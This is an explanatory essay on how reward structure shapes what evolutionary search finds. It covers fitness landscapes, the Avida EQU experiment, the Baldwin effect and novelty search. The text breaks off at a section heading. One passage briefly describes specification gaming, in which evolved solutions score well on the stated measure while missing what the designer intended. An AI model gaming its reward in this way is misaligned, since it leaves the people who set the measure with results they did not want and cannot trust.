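# How reward structure limits what evolution finds, and the case for richer environments

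## Selection, reward and environment: the two arguments stated

Evolution is change in the inherited traits of a population over generations. Natural selection is the part of this process that fits organisms to their surroundings. It happens when individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Biologists study evolution in living things, and programmers have run it on computers for about as long as modern computers have existed, either to study it or to produce designs such as circuits, robot controllers or other programs.

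Both versions have produced designs that nobody planned, but the computer versions often stall. Two arguments about reward may explain why. The first is that if an environment rewards only the finished solution, evolution will find no solution, or only those a few mutations away. The second is that a complex environment rewards many things unrelated to the solution, and some of these open routes to it.

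### Evolution as a procedure

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes the list in Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) as perhaps the most commonly cited set of conditions for natural selection. The list has three conditions: individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour; different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments; and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin pointed out that these conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance and do not require scarcity. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, that strain makes up a growing share of the population, which counts as natural selection.

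It does not require living things either. A program can copy a data structure, alter the copy at random and let some copies leave more descendants than others, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field. Such a procedure is called an evolutionary algorithm. The textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* describes the general scheme. The algorithm starts with a population of random candidates and scores each one. It then chooses parents, combines and mutates their encodings, scores the offspring and chooses which candidates go into the next generation, repeating these steps until a candidate is good enough or time runs out. The rule that assigns each candidate a numerical score is the fitness function, which "defines what improvement means", in the chapter's words.

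A run small enough to do by hand uses four strings of six binary digits, with 111111 as the target. The fitness function counts the ones. In each generation, the two highest-scoring strings survive, and each produces a copy with one randomly chosen digit flipped. These copies replace the other two strings.

| Population | Strings, with their scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 010010 (2), 100000 (1), 011010 (3), 001000 (1) | 7 |
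| After one generation | 011010 (3), 010010 (2), 111010 (4), 010000 (1) | 10 |
| After two generations | 111010 (4), 011010 (3), 111011 (5), 001010 (2) | 14 |

In the first round 011010 and 010010 survive. The copy of 011010 happens to gain a one in first place, while the copy of 010010 loses one. In the second round 111010 and 011010 score highest, so the line of 010010 dies out. A chance flip in the last place of 111010 then brings the population within one mutation of the target. The mutations have no direction, and two of the four are harmful, but they do little damage because the scoring removes such copies in the next round.

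Real algorithms use larger populations and often combine pieces of two parents. They also tend to pick parents at random, with better candidates more likely to be picked. Weak candidates keep a small chance because a search that follows only the current best gets stuck more easily.

If only the fitness function changes, so that 111111 scores one and every other string scores zero, all four starting strings tie. The algorithm then chooses parents at random, so 100000 is as likely to survive as 011010.

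### Who sets the reward

In the run above, someone picked a target and wrote a rule to score candidates against it. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where selection reflects the breeder's goals, and describe it as the usual method in engineering. An experimenter who wants a walking robot might score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls.

In the computer counterpart of natural selection, digital organisms compete for limited resources such as processor time or memory, and those that get enough reproduce. There is no target and no fitness function. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) describes the best-known early case, Thomas Ray's system Tierra. Ray placed one self-copying program in a block of blank memory. The copies filled the memory, the operating system removed older programs to make room, and occasional copying errors supplied variation.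 Programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants, although Ray had written no rule defining a good program.

An environment without a fitness function still has rewards. *Genesis* (2026), a paper on a platform for evolution without fitness functions, observes that nearly every evolutionary algorithm uses one and that biological evolution does not. But in nature, drought, predators and the food supply still cause some variants to leave more offspring than others. For the two arguments, "reward" therefore has to cover both the points a fitness function awards and the offspring an environment allows. Some systems combine the two. In Avida, programs copy themselves, but they can reproduce faster by performing computations that the experimenter has specified.

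Ray wrote that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", because organisms under it cannot invent their own fitness functions. Taylor is more careful, arguing that removing the fitness function is not enough for new ways of life to appear, because the world must also permit new kinds of interaction. Tierra's programming language allowed one program to search for, read and execute another's code, so parasites were possible. It did not allow many other relations between organisms, so no amount of selection could have produced them. Designers also fix more than the scoring rule. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) notes that all artificial systems then in existence hard-coded at least some of the machinery of evaluation, reproduction and variation.

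In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. This resembles evolution closely enough that Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, treat reward and fitness as related concepts. Reinforcement learning usually improves a single learner, often from rewards that arrive during an attempt, whereas evolution keeps a population of candidates and scores each one as a whole.

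### The fitness landscape

Both arguments rely on the fitness landscape, a picture the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a map that gives each possible genotype, or genetic sequence, a fitness. In this picture, fitness is height and a mutation is a step to a neighbouring point.

The six-digit strings make a landscape of 64 points with six neighbours each. Scoring each string by its number of ones gives the landscape a single peak, at 111111. From a string with three ones, a population can gain the three missing ones in any order, so there are 3! = 6 shortest routes to the top, and every step on each of them goes up. Biologists call such a route accessible. Some routes contain a downhill step when the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the genotype, so that the same flip helps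 in one string and hurts in another. A population can then end up on a local peak, where any one mutation leads down although there are higher points elsewhere. The all-or-nothing function makes a landscape that is flat except for one peak.

The picture misleads partly because a drawn hill has only two horizontal dimensions, while a string of a hundred digits can change in a hundred directions. In a 1931 letter recounted in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023), the statistician Ronald Fisher suspected that true peaks are rare in such spaces, because at most points that look like peaks in one direction, fitness still rises in another. Ridges of equal fitness might connect all the good genotypes, so that populations could wander between them without losing fitness. *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes* (2013) discusses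 this possibility but questions whether good genotypes must be spread so evenly.

Ruggedness alone is also a poor predictor of whether a high peak is accessible, Srivastava and colleagues conclude. In one standard model, each genotype gets a random height, which makes the landscape about as jagged as it can be. Yet with four possible letters per position and long genotypes, an average peak can be reached by uphill steps from about 53% of all genotypes. Other models have fewer peaks but almost no uphill routes between distant points. Even when an uphill route exists, it may be too long to be useful. Srivastava and colleagues cite a mathematical construction with only 120 positions in the genotype, on which a climb at one successful mutation per second would take longer than the present age of the universe, though nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature.

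For the argument about rich environments, the most important defect of a fixed fitness landscape is that fitness changes with the climate and with what other organisms are doing. Some biologists speak of "fitness seascapes" for this reason. A fixed landscape suits the hand-run algorithm well but Tierra poorly, because a parasite's fitness depends on how many hosts there are.

### Three ways reward can limit solutions

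People who say that reward limits what evolution finds may mean that evolution finds nothing because the reward is flat. Almost every candidate gets the same score, so selection has no differences to act on.

They may instead mean that reward leads the search to the wrong place. The slopes are real and the population climbs them, but they end at a local peak. Such reward is called deceptive because it rises along a path that leads away from the target.

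A search can also succeed but find only one kind of solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011) observe in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that an objective usually picks out a single point or a small set of points in the space of possibilities, and that innovation stops once the search meets its goal. This is fine for an engineer who needs one working gait for a robot, but someone who wants to know what gaits are possible learns very little.

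The problems have different remedies, so evidence about one does not apply to the others. For instance, partial credit can separate candidates that would otherwise all score the same, but badly chosen partial credit makes a reward deceptive.

### The argument from sparse reward

1. Selection keeps only what the environment rewards.
2. For a hard target, most steps towards it do not raise the target score.
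3. So where the target score is the only reward, search is close to blind for most of the way.

The first premise nearly follows from the definition of selection, though "only" overstates it. Variants that make no difference to fitness can spread by chance, and harmful ones can persist at low numbers long enough to acquire a second mutation that more than makes up for the first. But selection cannot reliably preserve an unrewarded change while the next several arrive.

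That is why the conclusion is "close to blind", and why solutions a few mutations away are an exception. Suppose a string of 100 binary digits has three wrong and the environment rewards only a perfect string. There are 161,700 ways to choose three digits, so randomly changing three digits at a time will fix the string about once in that many tries, which a computer can do easily. With six digits wrong, the figure is about 1.2 billion. From a random start, there are 2<sup>100</sup> strings to consider, or roughly 10<sup>30</sup>.

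If the fitness function instead counts ones, a search over the same hundred digits can start with a single string that is half right, flip one random digit at a time and keep only the flips that add a one. With *j* digits still wrong, a flip corrects one of them with probability *j*/100, so the average wait for a correction is 100/*j* flips. Adding the waits from *j* = 50 down to *j* = 1 gives about 450 flips. The target, strings and mutations are the same in both cases, so the reward accounts for the whole difference.

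So the argument depends on the second premise, and whether that premise is true depends on the target. It is false when the score counts ones. Lehman and Stanley think it holds for most targets worth pursuing, because the more ambitious the objective, they write, the less informative the slope that leads to it. A stepping stone, a variant from which the target lies within a few further changes, need not look like the target. Humans descend from flatworm-like ancestors, but a judge scoring worms for their likeness to humans would have had no good reason to favour the right worm. The objection also applies to graded scores. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) points out that a graded score based on resemblance can penalise stepping stones, which an all-or-nothing score would merely ignore.

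Lehman and Stanley blame the objective for the search's failure, assuming reasonable settings for the rest of the algorithm. Their argument depends heavily on that assumption, because how the designer encodes candidates and what a mutation can change determine what counts as one step. A target that is twenty unrewarded steps away in one encoding may be two steps away in another.

### The argument from rich environments

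1. A complex environment rewards many things besides the target.
2. Some of those things are stepping stones to the target.
3. Selection keeps them for the reward they bring at the time, so nobody needs to know in advance which ones will matter.

If all this holds, evolution in such an environment can reach targets that it would miss if only the target were rewarded. Biologists call the mechanism exaptation, in which a structure that evolved for one use later serves another. Lehman and colleagues give the example of feathers, which on a leading theory first evolved because they helped dinosaurs regulate their temperature, and only later helped birds to fly. Organisms also create rewards for one another, because each new way of life opens others for predators, parasites and scavengers.

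The third premise separates this argument from ordinary engineering. An experimenter who knows which simpler tasks make up a hard one can reward those too. Such intermediate rewards may work very well, but someone must already know the steps that lead to the hard task. The argument from rich environments makes the stronger claim that unrelated rewards will partly replace intermediate ones, without anyone needing that knowledge.

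The argument's weak point is the word "some" in the second premise. The premise holds even if only one in a million rewarded traits is a stepping stone, but that would be little use to a search with limited computing power. Adding rewards at random adds distractions along with useful rewards, and a population that is well rewarded for an irrelevant trait may never move on from it.

The history of life, in which a complex world with no target produced eyes, wings and brains, is weaker evidence against this worry than it seems. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, an essay on training artificial general intelligence, explains why. It contrasts an "easy paths hypothesis", that many environments lead readily to general intelligence, with a "hard paths hypothesis", that few do. Our own environment proves that such environments are possible, but it is little evidence of how common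 they are, because beings able to ask the question will always find themselves in an environment where general intelligence evolved. The problem is less severe for wings, because creatures without wings can ask about them too.

It follows from the third premise that an environment with more ways to earn reward generally has more that no designer had in mind, and selection keeps whatever earns reward. Lehman and colleagues liken the results to stories in which a genie grants the letter of a wish. Some results are inventions that the experimenter is glad to have. Others are specification gaming, which scores well on the stated measure but misses what its designer intended. Selection can favor either kind, because the designer's intention affects which candidates reproduce only to the extent that the reward reflects it.

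## When only the finished solution is rewarded

If the argument from sparse reward is right, waiting times should rise steeply with the number of unrewarded changes between a population and its target. Digital organisms are well suited to testing this because the experimenter knows every mutation rate and can rerun evolution under different rewards. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes the best-known test, which used Avida. Each population held 3,600 organisms, and each genome was a string of computer instructions of 26 kinds. Whenever an organism copied itself, each instruction had a 0.0025 chance of changing into one of the 25 others, so the chance of a particular instruction appearing at a particular place was 0.0001 per copy.

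### How long a population waits

If every organism makes one copy per generation, a specific change appears 3,600 × 0.0001 = 0.36 times per generation, or about once every 3 generations. The chance of two specific changes appearing in the same copy is 0.0001<sup>2</sup>, so the population waits about 28,000 generations for the pair. Each additional change multiplies the wait by 10,000, so three at once take about 280 million generations.

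The runs lasted about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. A run would probably end before a particular pair appeared, and could not be expected to produce a particular trio.

If the environment instead rewards each change separately, the first appears after about 3 generations. Its carriers take some more generations to multiply, then the second change appears after about 3 more, and so on. Rewarding the first change fills the population with its carriers, so the second can occur in any of thousands of individuals instead of just one, even though the mutation rate stays the same.

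### Drift and multiple routes

The changes don't have to arrive "at once", because harmless changes can persist by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. *A waiting time problem arising from the study of multi-stage carcinogenesis* (Durrett, Schmidt and Schweinsberg, 2007) calculates how much this helps. The work was motivated by cancer, where a cell often needs several mutations before it grows out of control.

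An organism with a harmless mutation is as likely to die as to reproduce, so most families descended from such organisms soon die out, but a few grow large by luck. Among *M* families, the largest will have something like *M*<sup>2</sup> members over its history. If the second change occurs at a rate of 0.0001, it takes about 10,000 carriers of the first change to produce it, and the largest of 100 families will have about that many. A new family starts every 3 generations or so, so the wait is about 280 generations instead of 28,000.

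For a population of size *N* with mutation rate *μ*, the wait for two changes is roughly 1/(*Nμ*<sup>1.5</sup>). Schweinsberg (2008), in *The waiting time for m mutations*, extended the result to longer chains, and for three changes the exponent on *μ* is 1.75.

| Specific changes needed | Generations, if all must arrive at once | Generations, with harmless intermediates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
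| 2 | 28,000 | 280 |
| 3 | 280 million | 2,800 |

The last column gives only orders of magnitude, because the formulas are most accurate when *Nμ* is far below 1, and here it is 0.36. At these settings, a population that needs more than about four changes has to wait for harmless mutations to spread to every member by luck, which takes about 10,000 generations each time.

That is still far better than multiplying by 10,000, but it is a strong reply to the argument from sparse reward only if organisms never lose what they have gained. They never do in Schweinsberg's model, because a lineage only adds mutations. In a real genome, the next mutation may undo an earlier one. Suppose a target needs specific instructions at 16 positions and a genome has 8 of them right. A random mutation at one of the 16 is as likely to hit a right instruction as a wrong one, but it always breaks a right one and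 repairs a wrong one only 1 time in 25. Drift therefore carries the genome away from the target.

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues prove in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014) that when the fitness landscape is flat outside the target, the expected search time grows exponentially with sequence length, unless the target region is extremely broad. Scattering many targets at random does not necessarily help, and neither does running many searches in parallel from distant starting points. A process such as gene duplication does help if it keeps producing new starting points a few mutations from the target, because one of the attempts soon succeeds even though most drift away.

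Even for a short sequence, the time evolution takes to find it can depend heavily on how close the population starts. *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* estimates how long a population takes to acquire an eight-letter DNA sequence that helps control a gene. The mean wait is about 375,000 years if the population already has a version with one wrong letter, and 650 million years if it does not.

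Having multiple routes also shortens the wait. If ten programs at the same distance would all solve the problem, the first appears in about a tenth of the time. When two harmless changes can come in either order, new carriers of one or the other appear twice as often as they would if the order were fixed. *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010) finds that a population is more likely to cross a flat region with many paths through it than one with a single path.

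But these gains are small compared with the gain from keeping partial progress, which cut the search for the hundred-digit string to about 450 flips. That gain remains large even if the changes must come in a fixed order. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) considers a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels and one random try per second. Opening it would take 10<sup>25</sup> years if all the wheels had to be right at once. If each wheel instead locks into place when it is right, the lock opens in about 10 minutes when the wheels must come right in a fixed order, and by Arthur's formula in about a minute and a half when any order will do.

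### The Avida experiment

This doesn't show how far apart useful programs are in a system that wasn't designed to make arithmetic easy. Lenski and colleagues started each population with identical organisms of 50 instructions. Fifteen of these copied the organism, and the other 35 did nothing. Each offspring killed and replaced either its parent or a neighbour on a grid, so organisms that copied themselves faster displaced slower ones.

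An organism earned extra speed by computing any of nine logic functions. It read two 32-digit binary strings, A and B, and had to output the correct answer for one of the functions. The hardest is EQU ("equals"), which gives a 1 wherever A and B have the same digit. For example, 1100 and 1010 produce 1001. The only logic instruction available was *nand*, which gives a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else, so an organism had to build every other function by combining *nand* steps with instructions that moved data.

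| Function | Output is 1 where | Fewest *nand* steps | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B match | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiplied, so an organism with all nine functions ran 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, times as fast as one with none. An organism was rewarded for each function only once in its lifetime, and only if all 32 digits of the answer were correct. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the simplest function, so every lineage needed at least two mutations to get its first reward.

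With all nine functions rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. The researchers then removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible choices. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, including at least one for each choice. The drop from 46% to 34% could be due to chance.

Finally, they rewarded only EQU, and none of 50 populations evolved it. These populations had smaller genomes and faster generations, so they tested an average of 21.5 million different genotypes, compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded. Both numbers are tiny fractions of the 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> possible genomes of length 50.

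Zero successes in 50 populations could still mean a small chance of success. If each population had a 6% chance, 50 straight failures would happen about once in 20 such experiments. But the difference between 0 and 23 out of 50 is far too large to be luck. The same contrast has appeared in hardware, where an oscillator circuit did not evolve when only the target was rewarded.

In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford (2011) report 20 Avida runs with no rewards for any function. Mutation alone produced seven of the eight functions simpler than EQU at some point, but never XOR or EQU itself. AND_N appeared in all 20 runs, but never in more than 26 organisms at once, out of a possible 3,600. Unrewarded stepping stones did appear, but too few organisms carried them for evolution to build much on them, which helps explain why rewarding only the target fails.

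### The paths to EQU

Avida can record every ancestor of every organism, so Lenski and colleagues could follow one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at its 111th step, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and it lost the function if any one of 35 was disabled. Its parent, which differed by a single mutation, could not perform EQU. The lineage had already assembled nearly everything it needed, and 22 of the 35 instructions were also used for simpler functions.

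The other successful populations followed the same pattern. In 19 of the 23, the last step to EQU was a single mutation, and in the other four it was a double mutation. The parents could already perform at least four of the eight simpler functions, and some could perform all eight. The rewards for these functions thus brought the population within one or two mutations of EQU, which is as far as a blind search can reach according to the waiting-time arithmetic.

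Some of the steps were harmful but turned out to be necessary. In the lineage the researchers followed, the mutation just before EQU appeared knocked out NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, but one of them produced the offspring that performed EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation in that offspring, EQU disappeared. They found the same dependence in two more of the 23 lineages.

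Barton and Zuidema (2003) argue in *Evolution*, a population genetics commentary, that this is less surprising than it looks. A mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction *s* survives for about 1/*s* generations, and a second mutation may rescue it before it disappears. A mutation that halves fitness lasts about two generations, which cuts the wait for one specific pair in Avida from 28,000 generations to about 14,000. That is roughly the length of a run, and there were many possible pairs. Barton and Zuidema warn that Avida's high mutation rate per site makes such rescues much more likely than in most living things.

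A follow-up experiment supports both points. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013), Avida populations in which harmful mutations could not occur ended up less fit than ordinary ones. The advantage of allowing harmful mutations shrank or vanished when the researchers substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate. Rescues of harmful mutations are also rare. Covert, one of the researchers, counts 36 rescues in 50 populations over 45,000 generations each, and 11 of those rescues proved necessary for further evolution.

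### How varied the solutions were

The EQU programs do not look like a narrow class of solutions, although a fixed reward is sometimes said to confine evolution to one. All 23 populations evolved under the same reward scheme, and *Once again, desperately dissing Avida*, a defence of the experiment on The Panda's Thumb, points out that they reached EQU in 23 different ways. EQU took between 51 and 721 steps to appear. The first genomes to perform it ranged from 49 to 356 instructions, of which EQU depended on 17 to 43. None of the eight simpler functions was indispensable, since each was missing from at least one of these genomes' parents.

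The reward specified the output but not the program that produced it, so the programs varied while the function stayed the same. This variety doesn't resolve the concern that evolution found only a narrow range of functions, because an organism that performed a useful computation outside the list of nine would have received no reward for it. The variety also came from separate populations, and a single run stopped at its first EQU program would have shown only one way to perform EQU.

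### Did the experiment stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues expected critics to object that they had chosen a target, EQU, that organisms could build from simpler functions that were also rewarded. They replied that this is "precisely what evolutionary theory requires", and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded.

Winston Ewert, a critic from the intelligent design movement, still made this complaint in 2014. The Panda's Thumb quotes him asking whether realistic cases meet the requirement and saying that Avida "has simply assumed an answer to that question". The Panda's Thumb replies that nobody can test a theory about stepping stones while ignoring them.

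Ewert and the experimenters are right about different claims. The theory is that complex functions evolve if simpler ones are rewarded and otherwise rarely do, and the experimenters tested this properly by varying only the rewards. No experiment in which the researcher sets the rewards can show whether natural environments reward suitable simpler functions. Ewert's objection doesn't weaken the argument from sparse reward, because it assumes that evolution needs the intermediate rewards.

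A better criticism concerns the size of the rewards. Nelson and Sanford note that even the smallest one doubles an organism's speed, whereas beneficial mutations that large are extremely rare in nature. They gave all nine functions the same smaller reward and looked for functions that spread to at least half the population. No function did at a bonus of 7.5% or less, and roughly half did at about 20%. The thresholds would probably be lower in the original experiment, because its organisms had about 0.225 mutations per genome per generation, compared with 0.85 in Nelson and Sanford's. Still, an intermediate reward has to be large enough for selection to spread a function faster than mutations destroy it.

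The researchers removed one or two of the eight simpler rewards, then all eight, but tried nothing in between, so the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough. The rewards were also all for logic functions, and the people who scaled them by difficulty knew how such functions build on one another. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of help reward shaping. The experiment provides good evidence for intermediate rewards but little evidence about unrelated ones.

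### When learning supplies the slope

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) keeps the target-only reward but changes the organism. The organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, which is useful only if all 20 are correct. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible networks, and one with 19 correct connections is worth no more than one with none. Hinton and Nowlan compare the good network to a needle in a haystack.

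Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 sets the connection correctly, a 0 sets it wrongly, and a ? leaves it for the organism to set by guessing during its life. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) reports that the simulation had 1,000 organisms with up to 1,000 guesses each. At the start, a quarter of the genes were 1, a quarter 0 and half ?. An organism that finds the good network on guess *g* has a fitness of 1 + 19(1 − *g*/1000). One that never finds it has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 connections right has a fitness of 20.

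With *q* genes left open and the rest right, each guess succeeds with a chance of 1 in 2<sup>*q*</sup>. Averaging the fitness formula over the organism's luck gives a slope:

| Genes left open, the rest being right | Average guesses needed, without a limit | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 256 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1.1 |
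| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |

A single wrong gene leaves an organism at the baseline fitness of 1, however good its other genes are. In the first generation, the chance of having no wrong gene is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, so about 3 of the 1,000 organisms have any chance of learning the solution. A typical one has 13 open genes and roughly twice the baseline fitness, which is enough for selection to favour it. Its descendants multiply, and the wrong genes disappear from the population. Offspring inherit none of what their parents learned, only the genes that made the learning possible. Biologists call it the Baldwin effect when behaviour that ancestors had to learn becomes innate. Selection weakens as organisms approach the maximum fitness, and many open genes remain, because an organism with four of them does almost as well as a perfect one.

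Santos and colleagues showed that evolution without learning can solve Hinton and Nowlan's problem. Hinton and Nowlan had reported that it never did, and they thought that mating would break up a perfect genotype even if one arose. But a perfect organism is 20 times as fit as the others, and mating with a random partner reproduces the perfect genotype about once in 19 times, so it leaves more than one perfect offspring on average and spreads. When Santos and colleagues ran the simulation without learning and with half the genes right at the start, the perfect genotype took over in 14 of 100 runs. With a population of about 10,000, it took over almost every time.

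This corrects the paper, but rewarding only the target is still a poor way to search. Evolution found the target because there were only about a million possible genotypes. Mating produces about 1,000 new combinations per generation, so a perfect one appears about once in 1,000 generations. With 40 genes instead of 20, the same population would need about a billion generations.

Learning has a similar limit. A thousand organisms with a thousand guesses each can make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are possible networks. Hinton and Nowlan suggested that a guess could be almost as useful to the search as a whole new organism, while Santos and colleagues estimated that it takes closer to ten guesses to match one new genotype. With 30 genes and the same number of guesses, even an arbitrarily large population needs more than 1,000 generations.

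Two of these critics later softened their verdict. In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) used the original starting mix and followed each run until either every organism had the perfect genotype or that outcome had become impossible. With learning, the perfect genotype took over in about 17% of runs. Without learning, they estimated the chance at about one in ten million. Much of that gap comes from the baseline. An open gene is useless to an organism that cannot learn, so only a quarter of the non-learners' genes started out right. When half start out right, non-learners also succeed in about 17% of runs, and their successful runs take about 170 generations on average, compared with about 2,000 for learners. Learning clearly speeds up the appearance of organisms that can solve the problem at all, whether or not they are born with the answer.

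Hinton and Nowlan concede the main point of the argument from sparse reward, that a population can only search at random when fitness has a single spike. Like intermediate rewards, their remedy works by "giving value to a partial, and otherwise useless, subset" of the genes, in the words of *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on their paper.

Hinton and Nowlan show that an environment can reward only the target without producing a flat fitness landscape. The environment in their model rewards only the good network, and the slope comes from the organism's learning during its lifetime. How sparse a reward is therefore depends partly on the organism. The organism must be able to recognise the good network when it finds it, and Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can start. The organism must also benefit from finding the network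 early, or organisms with few open genes would have little advantage over those with many.

Hinton and Nowlan leave open how much this effect matters in nature. They write that it is of little interest to biologists who believe that natural landscapes already have gentle slopes. They grant that evolution's success is a good reason to believe in such slopes, but add that learning and other adaptive processes may have helped to make them.

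## When reward points the wrong way

A deceptive reward, unlike a sparse one, gives selection plenty to act on. The population improves for many generations, but toward a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart is the obvious way to free them, but it doesn't work. You first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse.

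Under their loose working definition, a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the target in a reasonable time, which would include targets that give no signal. They also say a deceptive function misleads the search "by actively pointing the wrong way". This second description is more useful because it implies that a graded reward can be worse than no reward.

### A maze with a pocket

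Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) on a flat floor and the goal is 10 metres due north, at (0, 10). Between them is a pocket with walls on three sides, open to the south. Each candidate is a controller that drives the robot for a fixed time, and its score is 10 minus the robot's final distance from the goal.

| Where the robot stops | Distance to the goal (metres) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The start, (0, 0) | 10 | 0 |
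| The closed end of the pocket, (0, 8) | 2 | 8 |
| Outside the pocket, beside its mouth, (6, 2) | 10 | 0 |
| Past the pocket, level with the goal, (6, 10) | 6 | 4 |
| Nearly there, (2, 10) | 2 | 8 |
| The goal, (0, 10) | 0 | 10 |

Robots that drive north score higher the further they get, so they soon fill the population and end up in the closed end of the pocket. A robot that sets off round the outside earns nothing at first. It outscores the robots in the pocket only when it is within 2 metres of the goal, after covering about 18 metres of the 20-metre route. Selection will almost certainly have removed its ancestors long before any robot gets that far.

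Rewarding only robots that reach the goal would do less harm here. The robot at (6, 2) and the robots in the pocket would all score zero, so each would have the same chance of leaving descendants.

### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley's remedy is to stop rewarding closeness to the target. Their algorithm, novelty search, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones:

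1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour with a few numbers. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the place where the robot stops.
2. Compare this description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates. The candidate's novelty is its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours.
3. Choose the most novel candidates as parents and mutate them.
4. Add a candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
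5. Stop if a candidate has reached the target. This check plays no part in choosing parents.

The novelty of a candidate *x* is *ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μ<sub>i</sub>*), where *μ*<sub>1</sub> to *μ<sub>k</sub>* are its *k* nearest neighbours. Suppose *k* is 2 and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (0, 7), (0, 8) and (1, 8). A new robot that stops at (1, 7) is 1 metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1. A robot that stops at (6, 2) is 6.3 and 7.8 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is about 7.1. If the robots were scored by closeness to the goal instead, the one at (1, 7) would score 6.8 and the one at (6, 2) would score 0.

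Once several robots have stopped near (6, 2), that spot is no longer novel, so selection favours robots that go somewhere else, such as further round the pocket. The archive discourages the population from returning to places it has left.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is faster than trying everything because there are far fewer behaviours than genomes. Countless different controllers drive a robot into the same corner, and walls and physics rule out many other behaviours. They also combined novelty search with NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks by starting with small ones and adding neurons and connections through mutation. The search therefore tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

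### The maze and walking experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on two mazes with dead ends near the goal. The robot had six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. NEAT evolved populations of 250 networks to steer it, with up to 250,000 evaluations (attempts at the maze) per run. The conditions differed only in the rule for choosing parents, and there were 40 runs of each kind.

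| Maze | Parents chosen by | Runs that solved it, out of 40 | Average evaluations in solved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Chance | 21 | not reported |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Closeness to the goal | 3 | not reported |
| Hard | Chance | 4 | not reported |

The runs with random selection also indicate how a sparse reward would do, because an all-or-nothing reward leaves the choice of parents to chance until some robot reaches the goal. Rewarding closeness to the goal did much better than random selection in the medium maze but no better in the hard maze, although the score was the same and gave the search plenty of signal. NEAT already protects variety by making similar networks share their reward, so the population's failure in the hard maze isn't simply due to a lack of diversity. But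 Lehman and Stanley designed that maze to be deceptive, so the result shows how harmful deception can be and gives little evidence of how common it is.

They then evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, with 50 runs for each method. Nearly all early controllers fall over, and a reward for distance favours the ones that fall furthest. A controller that has begun to move its legs rhythmically may fall sooner and earn less reward. Novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when distance was rewarded. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from rewarding distance walked 6.8 metres.

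The walking result is weaker evidence than the maze result. Novelty search recorded the robot's position every second, while the distance score used only its final position, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information. Lehman and Stanley reply that a distance score could not have used this information without favouring a particular style of walking. They also did not include runs with random selection, so it is unclear whether rewarding distance worked better than random selection.

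### Aiming at pictures that already exist

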